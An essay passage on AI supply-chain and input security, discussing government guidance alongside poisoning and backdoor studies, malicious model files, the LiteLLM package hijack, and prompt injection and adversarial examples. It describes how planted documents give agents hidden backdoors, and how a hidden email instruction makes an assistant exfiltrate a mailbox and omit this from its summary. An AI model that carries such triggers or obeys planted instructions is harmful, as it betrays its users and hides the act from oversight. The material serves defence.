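For crawled data, the agencies recommend relying on consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to poison many sites rather than one. This might work for famous landmarks. It seems less promising for text, because most useful pages exist in only one place, and dropping them all would leave a developer with little to train on. An attacker could also fake a consensus by planting the same false claim on a few hundred cheap websites. The agencies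 seem to recognise that this is weak protection, because they advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it until better infrastructure exists.

### Outnumbering the poison

If poisoned data passes the integrity checks, the remaining defences are statistical. The NSA and its partners recommend anomaly detection, which removes unusual-looking data points before training, and sanitisation, which filters, samples and normalises the data so that outliers have less effect. They also suggest having an ensemble of different models vote on each answer, in the hope that the poison has affected only a few of them. If the poisoned examples are few, they suggest adding enough clean data to outnumber them, so that the model loses what it learned from them.

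The last suggestion is intuitive, and until recently most researchers seem to have thought about poisoning in a similar way, as a percentage of the data. If an attacker needs to control 0.1% of the training text, doubling the text doubles the attacker's work. On this view, the largest models should be the safest, since no attacker could write 0.1% of their training text.

Five months after *AI Data Security* appeared, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this was wrong, at least for a simple backdoor. The British government's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study. It concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of general text.

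The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text, which made eight combinations of model size and amount of text. They trained each combination three times with each amount of poison, for 72 models in total.

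A poisoned document consisted of up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then 400 to 900 random tokens of gibberish. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and to write normally otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which is high when a text is unpredictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

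The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. Although this was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest model's, the attack worked about equally well on both.

The experiments with half and double the text test the agencies' advice almost directly. A model with 2 billion parameters normally trains on about 40 billion tokens, of which the poison makes up 0.00105%. If the developer doubles the text to 80 billion tokens, the share falls to 0.00053%, but the model still trains on 250 poisoned documents and still learns the backdoor. The agencies said their advice applies when there are few poisoned examples. The advice should therefore have worked here, since 250 documents in tens of billions of tokens are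 surely few.

The result also held for backdoors that did more than produce gibberish. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered rather than their share. They also tested fine-tuning, with a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, behaved similarly when they fine-tuned it through the company's public service.

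When the researchers stopped adding poison and continued training on clean text only, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Clean data may therefore help defenders if it comes after the poison, even though it doesn't help when mixed in with it. The evidence is thin, since the researchers compared only three ways of mixing in the poison and couldn't explain why the backdoors faded at different speeds. Developers also can't easily train on clean data last unless they know which data are clean.

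### How far the 250 documents generalise

According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report cites the 250-document figure against the idea that bigger datasets dilute poison. The figure is a good argument against that idea, but it doesn't show that 250 documents can make any model do anything. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the largest model in the study was small compared with the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise notes that the study doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. Souly and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test whether a backdoor would survive the training that developers do after pretraining, before they release a model, to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests.

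Researchers connected with Anthropic have since tested that in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Three further stages of training, on data free of planted poison, turned each model into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's website, which would give the attacker control of the machine.

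The researchers tried two triggers. One was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths can occur naturally on the target's computers, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything after the poisoning. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

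The backdoor survived in the finished agents. When the trigger was the file path, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, it succeeded on only 10.5% of prompts for the largest model. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned agents almost never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a buyer who evaluated one in the usual way would have had no reason to suspect a backdoor.

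However, a poisoned share of 0.1% is roughly 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, the attack succeeded on just 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. That is a much weaker effect than in the 2025 study, with ten times as many documents. They tried these smaller amounts only with the rare string, so the file path might have worked better. They also trained every model on the same amount of text, so the number and share of poisoned documents always rose and fell together, and we can't tell from the study which of the two matters for this kind of backdoor.

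The evidence on that question is better for fine-tuning. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly call a software tool, and varies the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Adding clean data to a fixed number of poisoned examples gave no protection, and even helped the attacker by making the backdoor harder to notice. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models made no secret call on at least 98% of prompts without the trigger. With less clean data, the backdoor was more likely to activate without the trigger and so be detected.

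Across these studies, the number of poisoned examples needed seems to depend on the behaviour and the stage of training, and 250 is probably near the low end. But two studies that varied the amount of clean data separately found that adding more doesn't help. Both found this for fine-tuning, and one also found it for pretraining. The agencies should withdraw their advice to add clean data, or at least limit it to clean data that comes after the poison. However, the evidence comes from a fairly small group of researchers. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, co-wrote the 2023 study, the 2025 study and the one by Hu and colleagues.

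### Filters and ensembles

Filtering is also harder when an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned documents. Suppose 250 are enough and 100 are too few, as in the 2025 study. If the attacker plants 500, a filter has to catch 80% of them to get down to 100, and if the attacker plants 5,000, it has to catch 98%. Writing more documents takes the attacker very little effort, while each extra percentage point is harder for the defender to achieve than the last. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch almost everything.

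How much a filter can catch depends on what the poisoned text looks like. The gibberish documents from the 2025 study would probably be easy to find, since hundreds of random tokens in a row stand out from normal text. Hu and colleagues compared two less obvious kinds of poisoned document. Some were imitation transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and the agent replies with the malicious command. Others were ordinary-looking texts, such as a note about a software update, that mentioned in passing that a certain path triggers the command. They had an AI model write these on thousands of topics in 50 styles so that they wouldn't resemble each other.

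The subtler texts worked much better. With the file path as trigger, they gave the 92.7% success rate for the largest model, against 3.2% for the transcripts. The researchers suggest that the transcripts teach the model a habit, which later training overwrites, while the plain texts teach it a supposed fact that later training never contradicts. The result is a problem for anomaly detection, because the more effective poison is also harder to spot. A filter could still search for the malicious command, but only if the defender already knew what to look for.

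Ensembles work somewhat better in theory, provided their models are trained on separate data. Models trained on the same web crawl are all exposed to the same poison, so a vote among them achieves nothing. If a developer instead splits the data into five separate parts and trains one model on each, an attacker's 250 documents would come to about 50 per model, well below the 100 that failed in the 2025 study. The attacker could respond by planting 1,250 documents or more, so splitting the data makes the attack harder but doesn't remove the threat. Each model also learns from only a fifth of the data and will probably be worse for it, which may be acceptable for a bag scanner but hardly for a large language model.

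An organisation has the best chance of proving data unchanged when it collected the data itself, because it then has a trusted original. The museum's contractor, for example, may fine-tune the scanner on a few thousand local pictures it has collected. Two people can look through those in a week, record a hash for each and sign the set. They can then check the signature before every training run. For the web data used to train the original model, the museum depends on the company that trained it. Hu and colleagues argue that the origin of pretraining data should count as part of an agent's security, and the agencies had already put reliable sources and provenance first in their list of ten best practices. The museum should therefore ask the supplier where the data came from, whether the download program checked the hashes, and what the supplier did about pages without hashes.

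## Models, software and services taken from suppliers

Organisations take more than training data from others. In their joint supply chain guidance of March 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners divide these supplies into five components, and an attacker can compromise any of them before it reaches the buyer. The museum's bag scanner probably depends on all five, even if the museum thinks of it as a single purchase.

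| Component | What enters the organisation | How an attacker can compromise it | Main controls in the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Outside datasets for training and fine-tuning | Poisoning; recovering sensitive training data from the finished model | Quarantine and testing, trusted sources, hashes and signatures, removal of sensitive details |
| Machine learning models | A trained model, often with settings files and program code | Malicious code in the files, malware hidden in the weights, backdoors, inputs designed to evade the model | Safe file formats, signatures, performance tests, a register of approved versions |
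| AI software | Frameworks, libraries and tools | Known vulnerabilities, packages with look-alike names, hijacked releases | Checksums, malware scans, a list of software parts, least privilege, patches |
| Infrastructure and hardware | Graphics processors and other AI chips, with their drivers and firmware | Flaws or malicious code in the drivers and firmware | Signed drivers and firmware, verified boot, separate management networks |
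| Third-party services | Anything from cloud storage to a whole AI system | A breach at the supplier, at one of its own suppliers, or through another customer on the same machines | Vendor assessments, audit rights, contracts that divide responsibilities |

The agencies describe eleven kinds of mitigation for models but only a paragraph's worth for hardware. That seems right, because AI hardware mostly has the same problems as other hardware, while models have more unusual ones. A model file that looks like data can contain a program, and nobody can tell from the weights how a model will behave in every situation.

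### Model files that run code when loaded

Suppose the museum's contractor finds a better image recognition model on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, and wants to build the next version of the scanner on it. The model's developers had to convert it from data in their computer's memory into a file, which is called serialisation. Python, the language most AI developers use, has a built-in format for this called pickle.

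A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and the loading program carries them out. One instruction can fetch almost any Python function, and another can run that function with values from the file. Developers need this flexibility to save complicated objects. An attacker can use the same two instructions to fetch the function that runs operating system commands and give it a command that sends the contractor's passwords to a remote server. The command runs as the file loads, before the contractor has tried the model on any pictures.

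*PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) says security researchers have warned about this since 2011. In 2022, Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, which stores only the values of the weights, so the loading program doesn't have to run anything from the file. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend such formats, or a "weights-only" setting that makes the loading program refuse unfamiliar functions, and say these methods rarely have significant downsides.

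That is a little optimistic for older models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories (the folders in which developers publish models) that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function blocked by the weights-only setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some library developers switch the setting off so that their users' models will load, which leaves the users without its protection.

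Pickle seems to be losing ground. In March 2025, 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 9.3% of the 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes old repositories, but they suggest that most developers of new models now choose a safer format. The old files are still online, though, and the contractor may well want one of them.

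A model repository can be unsafe even if its weight file is safe, because it may also contain program code. Some models have an unusual design that standard software can't run, so their developers publish Python files along with the weights. If the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option, the loading program runs these files with the same access to the computer as any other program the user runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) analysed around 45,000 repositories with such code on five platforms.

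A fake model can carry malware without containing any weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake language model on Hugging Face whose settings file pointed to Python code that stole passwords. Five hours later the same account published another fake model with no weights, and Hugging Face's checks gave no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

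### Why a scan for malicious code misses a backdoor

A model scanner reads a file without loading it and looks for signs of malicious code. For pickle files, scanners usually compare the functions the file would import with a list of safe or dangerous ones. This method can flag harmless models and miss malicious ones, because harmless models sometimes need functions that an attacker could also use. PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of 706 harmless models in tests by Qin and colleagues. Attackers can also pack the pickle instructions into an archive that the AI framework can open but the scanner can't.

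Qin and colleagues built a scanner that follows what each function would do in the file. It detected all 92 malicious models in their test and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. They assembled the test themselves, so the scanner may do worse against attackers who have studied it. But tools can clearly scan pickle files better than most do now.

Even a perfect scanner of this kind would not find a backdoor in the weights. To make one, an attacker could download the clean image model and fine-tune it on pictures of knives with a certain sticker next to them, all labelled "umbrella". This changes many weights slightly, as any fine-tuning does. The attacker then saves the result as a safetensors file and uploads it. The file fetches no functions and runs no commands, so a scanner that reports no malicious code is correct. Together, the changed weights make the model label a knife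 as an umbrella when the sticker is next to it, and there is no list of dangerous weights to compare them with.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners distinguish between model poisoning that makes the whole model worse, poisoning that affects only certain categories, and backdoors. A buyer who tests the model thoroughly has a good chance of noticing the first two, but will notice a backdoor only if the tests happen to include its trigger.

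The agencies also suggest "refining" a model before use by fine-tuning it, compressing it or removing some of its weights. They say this can reduce some poisoning, and they are right to be cautious. The backdoors that Hu and colleagues planted survived further training, so a contractor who fine-tunes a downloaded model on local pictures shouldn't assume that any backdoor is gone.

Refining makes more sense against stegomalware, which is ordinary malware hidden in a model file. Changing the last few binary digits of a weight hardly affects the model's answers, so an attacker can use those digits to store pieces of a program. The program does nothing until other code extracts and runs it, and refining the model changes the weights, which is likely to damage the program. In the October 2025 version of the guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote that stegomalware scanners had "proven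 effective" against certain hiding methods. The joint version omits this claim and tells users to judge security tools for themselves.

### One model from download to approval

Neither the joint guidance nor *Deploying AI Systems Securely* contains a complete procedure for a downloaded model, but their recommendations fit together fairly well.

The contractor first checks that the account really belongs to the laboratory that developed the model and that the name is spelled correctly. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who copy a good model, add malicious code, and present the result as an improved version. Popularity is poor evidence that a supplier is honest. In another campaign that JFrog uncovered in November 2026, attackers gave each other's GitHub projects about 340,000 stars, which are similar to likes, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands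 of fake game-cheat pages*. The contractor should also look for documentation of the model's training data and known limitations.

Next, the contractor checks the laboratory's digital signature on the file or, if there isn't one, compares the file's hash with the one the laboratory published. This detects a file that someone changed in transit, but not one that an intruder uploaded from the laboratory's own account along with a new hash.

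In *Deploying*, the NSA and its partners tell organisations to inspect imported models in a "secure development zone" before running them on the company network. The contractor could then inspect the file on a separate computer with no stored passwords and no connection to the museum's systems. If the model runs malicious code when it loads, the damage stays on that computer.

On that computer, the contractor scans the files and reads any Python code and settings that came with them. The NSA and its partners recommended AI-specific scanners "if and when available", and more have become available since 2024. If the model exists only as a pickle file, the contractor should try the weights-only setting, and if that fails, probably look for another model.

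Next, the contractor tests the model's behaviour on a few thousand pictures from the museum's own camera and compares its mistakes with those of the current scanner. Some of the pictures should be difficult, with knives half hidden or badly lit, and some should include stickers and patterns that might trigger a backdoor. A backdoored model will still pass if its trigger is a sticker that nobody thought to try.

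Finally, someone at the museum approves the model and enters it in a model registry, a list of the exact versions that the organisation has verified, tested and approved. The entry could include the file's hash, the test results and the name of the person who approved it. The museum has to verify and test each new version before anyone uses it. The NSA and its partners also say organisations should keep hashes of each release in a secure vault and be able to return quickly to the last version that worked.

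A case from November 2026 gives some idea of how much this procedure would help. The security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). All five used GGUF, a format for running language models on one's own computer. Like safetensors, GGUF stores data rather than instructions. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The count had reached 2,807 when Hugging Face removed them two days later, according to 黃's *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report for the Hong Kong news site HK01.

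In two of the models, the attacker had attached a Windows program after the last of the weights, in a part of the file that the software running the model never reads. The program could take over the user's computer, but nothing in the file started it. On 26 November, the attacker changed the chat template, a short script in the file that arranges the text of a conversation before the model reads it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that from then on, the model began every reply with a command that would unpack and run the hidden program if the user copied it into Windows. The templates in the other three models instructed AI agents to download and run a script themselves.

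Choosing a non-executable format would not have stopped this attack. Safetensors doesn't allow extra data at the end of a file, but models in that format still depend on a separate settings file, which an attacker can alter in the same way. The later steps would have worked better. A buyer who had approved a version from 25 November and refused automatic updates would have had the malicious program on disk but not the command to run it. Testing the new version would have revealed a strange command at the start of the first reply.

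Five repositories out of more than three million is a tiny share, but Malspark was looking for hidden programs and suspicious templates. Its scan does not show how many models on the site have backdoors in their weights.

### Encrypting a file does not prove who made it

In *Deploying*, the NSA and its partners advise organisations to confirm the origin and integrity of every file with "cryptographic methods, digital signatures, and checksums". This is sound advice, but their example, "encrypt safetensors to protect their integrity and confidentiality", is odd. Encryption protects confidentiality because only someone with the key can read the file, but only some encryption methods also protect integrity.

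With some common encryption methods, an attacker who doesn't know the key can still change a chosen bit of the decrypted file by changing the same bit of the encrypted file. Publicly available models are especially vulnerable because the attacker can download the original, make a backdoored version of the same size, and calculate which bits to change to turn one into the other. The owner decrypts the file as usual and gets the backdoored model.

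Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a check value that nobody can calculate without the key, so decryption fails if anyone without the key has changed the file. The NSA and its partners may have had this in mind, but they don't mention it. Even authenticated encryption usually relies on a single secret key, so everyone who can read the file can also produce a new one that passes the check. Passing the check shows only that the file came from somebody with the key, and in a large organisation that could be many people.

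Hashes and digital signatures show whether data has been changed, but they don't keep it secret. Signatures also avoid the problem of the shared key, because people who can check a signature can't create a new one.

For the downloaded image model, the contractor needs the laboratory's signature and a hash in the museum's own registry. Encrypting the file would be pointless because anybody can download it. After the contractor has fine-tuned the model on pictures of visitors' bags, the museum has a reason to keep the weights secret and should both encrypt and sign them. None of these methods helps if the model already had a backdoor when the laboratory signed it. *AI Data Security*, which the NSA and its partners published a year after *Deploying*, covers hashes, signatures and encryption under separate headings, which is much clearer.

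### What changed between October and March

The March 2026 revision added four sections, according to its official log. In two of them, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to assess the integrity of their supply chains and to revise their risk management, for example by planning how to respond to supply chain incidents. Of the other two, one covers quarantine and testing and the other covers performance testing.

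The quarantine section applies only to data. It advises organisations to keep outside data on dedicated, isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content, poisoning and watermarks, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The guidance has no equivalent section for models, even though a model file can run code, which a list of labelled pictures normally can't do. The advice to quarantine models therefore still comes from the 2024 text, which Japan, South Korea and Singapore didn't sign. The agencies should add that advice to the supply chain guidance when they next revise it.

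The October version had a short passage on testing and monitoring, which the partners have since split in two and expanded. In the section on performance testing, they now recommend testing a model at the start and throughout its life. They warn that comparing new results with old ones is worthless if an attacker has tampered with the old ones too.

Some of the more useful changes aren't in the log. The model registry is new, but neither it nor the section that contains it is in the log. The new demand for an AI bill of materials isn't listed specifically either, and presumably falls under "added more details". The revision also removed some survey figures. In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre reported that around 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning and around 65% had suffered an AI-related data leak. In March, these figures became "several organisations" and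 "the majority". The Centre gives no reason, but most organisations would struggle to know whether anyone had poisoned their data, so a survey of them is not very good evidence of how often it happens.

NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning gives each type of attack a code. Both versions of the guidance list the relevant codes under every risk in the data and model sections except low-quality data, but list none for the risks from software, hardware and services. Malicious code in model files, for example, is "part of NISTAML.05", while model poisoning has three codes and the exposure of training data has six. A security analyst can look up a code to find a more technical description of the attack.

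The joint version also maps the guidance to ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of techniques used to attack AI systems. This mapping is much coarser, because it links the whole document to a single entry, "AI Supply Chain Compromise". An analyst can use it to find where to start reading, but not to distinguish one risk from another.

### A hijacked software package

Even a harmless model needs software to run it, and a typical AI system uses many packages that other people wrote. One such package is LiteLLM, which lets a program use many language models through the same interface. On 24 March 2026, less than three weeks after the joint guidance came out, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

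According to the LiteLLM developers' *Security Townhall Updates*, the first malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared at 10:39 UTC, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) describes malware that started automatically, collected passwords, access keys and files, and sent them to a remote server. Anyone who had installed and run either version was told to assume that an attacker had every credential the package could access.

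The developers say that the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38, which would mean they were available for three hours. The longer figure looks more likely because, in that timeline, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, when the packages had been online for more than an hour, and FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) confirms that the company was the first to report it to PyPI.

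The attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the LiteLLM developers used when preparing releases. A compromised copy of the scanner exposed a token that gave access to the project. The agencies' advice to scan software and models is still good, but a scanner is also software from a supplier, and it often has access to everything it checks. An organisation should therefore give it as few permissions as possible and no access to the keys for publishing releases.

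Checksums from PyPI wouldn't have helped, because the attackers published the malicious versions as ordinary releases. According to the developers' statement in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, customers who ran the official LiteLLM server image were safe because it used fixed versions of its packages instead of fetching the latest ones.

Although the agencies advise keeping software up to date, organisations that installed every update immediately were more likely to get the malware. But an organisation that never updates will eventually be running software with known security holes. The agencies' rule for models is to verify and test each new version before approving it. Applying that rule to packages too would be a reasonable compromise, with an exception for urgent security fixes.

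Afterwards, the developers checked the previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering. An outside company, Veria Labs, reviewed their findings. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) records that the developers also published checksums for the audited versions and, on 30 March, released a clean version from a rebuilt release system.

### Bills of materials

When news like this breaks, an organisation first needs to know whether it has the package. A software bill of materials lists all the components in a piece of software, ideally with exact versions. An organisation that has one for each system can search them for LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 within minutes. Without them, somebody has to examine every system, and may miss a copy that another product installed in the background.

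An AI bill of materials does the same for the parts that an ordinary software list leaves out, such as the training data and the model the developer started from. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners tell organisations to require and maintain both kinds of list, or equivalent documentation. If researchers later found that a popular image dataset contained poisoned pictures, the museum could check whether its scanner was trained on it.

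The list's accuracy depends on the supplier's knowledge and honesty. A company that fine-tuned somebody else's model may not know what data the original developer used, and an entry such as "public web data" is true but gives the museum almost no information. The agencies describe purpose-built AI bills of materials as "emerging", so a buyer who demands one today may get a document in an unfamiliar format, or none, which is why the phrase "or equivalent documentation" is useful.

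The agencies hope that such lists will eventually support reproducible builds, in which a user builds the model from its components and confirms with a checksum that the result matches the published one. This works for ordinary software but is much less practical for a large model, because the user would have to repeat the training, which is expensive and rarely produces exactly the same weights.

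### Services, contracts and certificates

If the museum sends its pictures to a supplier's service, it never receives the model file, so it can't quarantine, scan or register it. It can still test the service's answers, but the supplier might change the model the next day. Here the agencies rely mainly on assessing the supplier and on the contract. They suggest clauses that restrict the use of the customer's data for training, give the customer a right to audit, and specify who is responsible for what. A government department may be able to negotiate all of this, but a museum buying a standard service from a large cloud company will probably have to accept the company's terms or choose another supplier.

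*AI Data Security*, by the NSA and its partners, recommends a certificate of clean data, but this can't be a guarantee because the paper concedes that filtering web-scale data is a best effort. CPO Magazine similarly objected that developers of large language models can't really screen everything they collect, although this is feasible for smaller, single-purpose systems.

The agencies propose two different certificates. Suppliers of models would make only the weak promise about known compromised data. The curator of a web-scale dataset would certify, to the best of their ability, that it contained no malicious or inaccurate material when published. The web is full of mistakes, so hardly any honest curator of billions of web pages could sign this stronger certificate, and the curators who do will mostly be those who are careless about what they sign.

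A certificate might still be worth having for legal reasons. If a supplier signed it knowing that the data was poisoned, the supplier would have made a false statement, and the museum might be able to recover some of its losses.

For large models, the demands in the joint supply chain guidance are better than requiring a certificate, which the guidance doesn't mention. It recommends that buyers look for a list of data sources and known limitations, and make sure that suppliers report incidents. A supplier can honestly meet both demands without claiming that the data is clean. The duty to report is particularly valuable because researchers may find poisoned data years after the sale, while a certificate issued at purchase would reflect only what the supplier knew then.

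## Prompt injection and other manipulated inputs

Manipulated inputs can make a model malfunction even when its training data is clean and its supplier is honest, and an attacker can sometimes deliver them just by sending an email. Prompt injection works on language models, while adversarial examples work on almost any kind of model.

### One stream of text

Suppose the museum uses a language model to sort job applications. The developer writes an instruction to score each CV against the requirements, and the program pastes the CV below it and sends both to the model. One applicant has added an instruction to approve the CV, written in invisible white text. The model now has two instructions, one from the developer and one from the applicant. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a blog post that the UK's NCSC published in December 2025, gives a similar example.

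The model processes all of this as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from everything before it. Developers can mark where outside text begins and train the model to prioritize their instructions, but no part of the software enforces the boundary. The marks are just more tokens, and the training only makes the model less likely to follow instructions in the outside text.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a name directly into a query, a visitor can type a piece of SQL and make the database run it. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command.

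This works because a database handles commands and values differently. A language model handles all text the same way, so developers cannot apply the same cure. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the NCSC had said two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". The comparison was already a warning, but it could also suggest that a cure would follow.

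### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

Prompt injection can be direct, where the attacker types instructions into the system, or indirect, where the attacker leaves them in something the system will read later, such as a web page or a CV. Jailbreaking is defined by its aim, which is to get a model to break its developer's rules, such as those against helping people build weapons. Most jailbreaks are direct, because the person who wants the forbidden answer is usually the one typing.

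*Engaging* illustrates prompt injection with "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a family of prompts that asked ChatGPT to play a character without the usual restrictions. OpenAI blocked these prompts several times, but users kept writing new ones. DAN is a jailbreak, in which users evade the model's rules to get something they want. A manager who read only this example in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that misbehaving users cause prompt injection and that a company with sensible staff had little to worry about.

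Jailbreaking is still easy. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026) reports that researchers in Italy got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by writing their requests in elaborate verse.

In indirect injection, the user is honest and is the victim. ANSSI and its partners listed hostile instructions from connected sources as a risk in 2025, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners explain the attack more plainly in their May 2026 guidance on agents. They write that a web search can add outside text to a model's prompt, which can enable "indirect prompt injection attacks". They also describe phishing emails containing malicious prompts that get an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

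An indirect attack often doesn't need a jailbreak, because the attacker can ask for something users request every day, such as forwarding an email. A model may be trained to refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but forwarding an email is harmful only if the wrong person asked for it, and the model can't reliably tell who asked.

### How one email can leak a mailbox

Suppose the museum's registrar, who arranges loans of artworks, has an AI assistant that can read and search her mailbox and send messages. She asks it to summarise her new mail, which includes an attacker's email asking about opening hours. The email also contains instructions, in white text below the signature, to find messages about insurance values, send them to an outside address, and leave this out of the summary.

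The assistant's program adds the new messages to the prompt, after the developer's instructions and the registrar's request. The model then generates a call to the search tool. Because the assistant has permission to search the mailbox, the program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. The model next generates a call to send an email containing the insured values and shipping dates, and the program sends it. Finally, the model writes a summary that mentions a question about opening hours.

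The assistant has used only the permissions it already had, and the attacker hasn't stolen a password or installed malware. Removing the assistant's permission to send email might not be enough, because many programs automatically load the pictures in an answer. The model could include a picture whose web address points to the attacker's server and contains the confidential text. The text would leave the museum as soon as the program tried to load the picture.

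Researchers have found flaws like this in real products. *Счет с подменой реквизитов, который видит только ИИ*, an article on the Russian accountants' site Klerk.ru, describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. A specially written email could extract data from a user's mail, files and chats when the user later asked Copilot a question, even if they hadn't clicked on anything. Microsoft had fixed the flaw in May and said nobody had exploited it.

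Two months later, researchers at the browser company Brave showed a similar problem in Perplexity's AI browser, Comet. When they asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, it followed commands hidden in a comment, and an attacker could have used this to get a one-time login code. Perplexity released a fix, which Brave considered incomplete.

Criminals seem to be trying the method too, so the agencies' phishing example from May no longer looks hypothetical. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Barracuda sells email security, so it has a commercial interest in publicizing the threat, and an assistant may well ignore the instructions in these emails.

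### A song played slightly too fast

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Unlike a prompt injection, it contains no instructions. *Engaging* describes a hypothetical music-sharing service that uses AI to check uploads for copyright. A user speeds up a protected song so slightly that any listener would still recognise it, but the song passes the check and the service publishes it.

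Write f for the model, x for the original input and f(x) for the model's answer. The attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with |d| ≤ ε.

Here |d| is the size of the change, and ε is a limit small enough that a person wouldn't notice the change or wouldn't care. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer t needs f(x + d) = t, which is usually harder.

A simplified bag scanner shows why such small changes exist. Suppose a picture has 150,000 brightness values between 0 and 1. The scanner multiplies each value by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, adds up the results, and reports a knife if the total is above zero. The attacker changes every value by 0.01, a barely visible amount, in whichever direction lowers the total. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00001, but together they lower it by 1.5. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically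 moving the total by about 0.004. A scanner can therefore work well with dirty lenses and bad lighting but still fail when someone deliberately alters the picture.

Real neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but they often respond to small changes enough like one for the attack to work. An attacker who has the weights can calculate a good d directly, while one who doesn't has to try variations and watch the answers.

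The song fits the formula only if we choose the right measure of size. A song that plays 2% too fast is one second ahead after 50 seconds, so it differs from the original at almost every moment, and |d| is large. If we measure the change in speed instead, |d| is small. A sticker on a bag needs another measure, because it changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Developers who make a model robust to one kind of small change can't assume that it will withstand the others.

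A lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as "kind of like adversarial examples". The comparison is fair because both attack a trained model through its input. But an injected instruction can be a whole paragraph of plain English rather than a small change to existing input, as long as nobody reads it before the model does.

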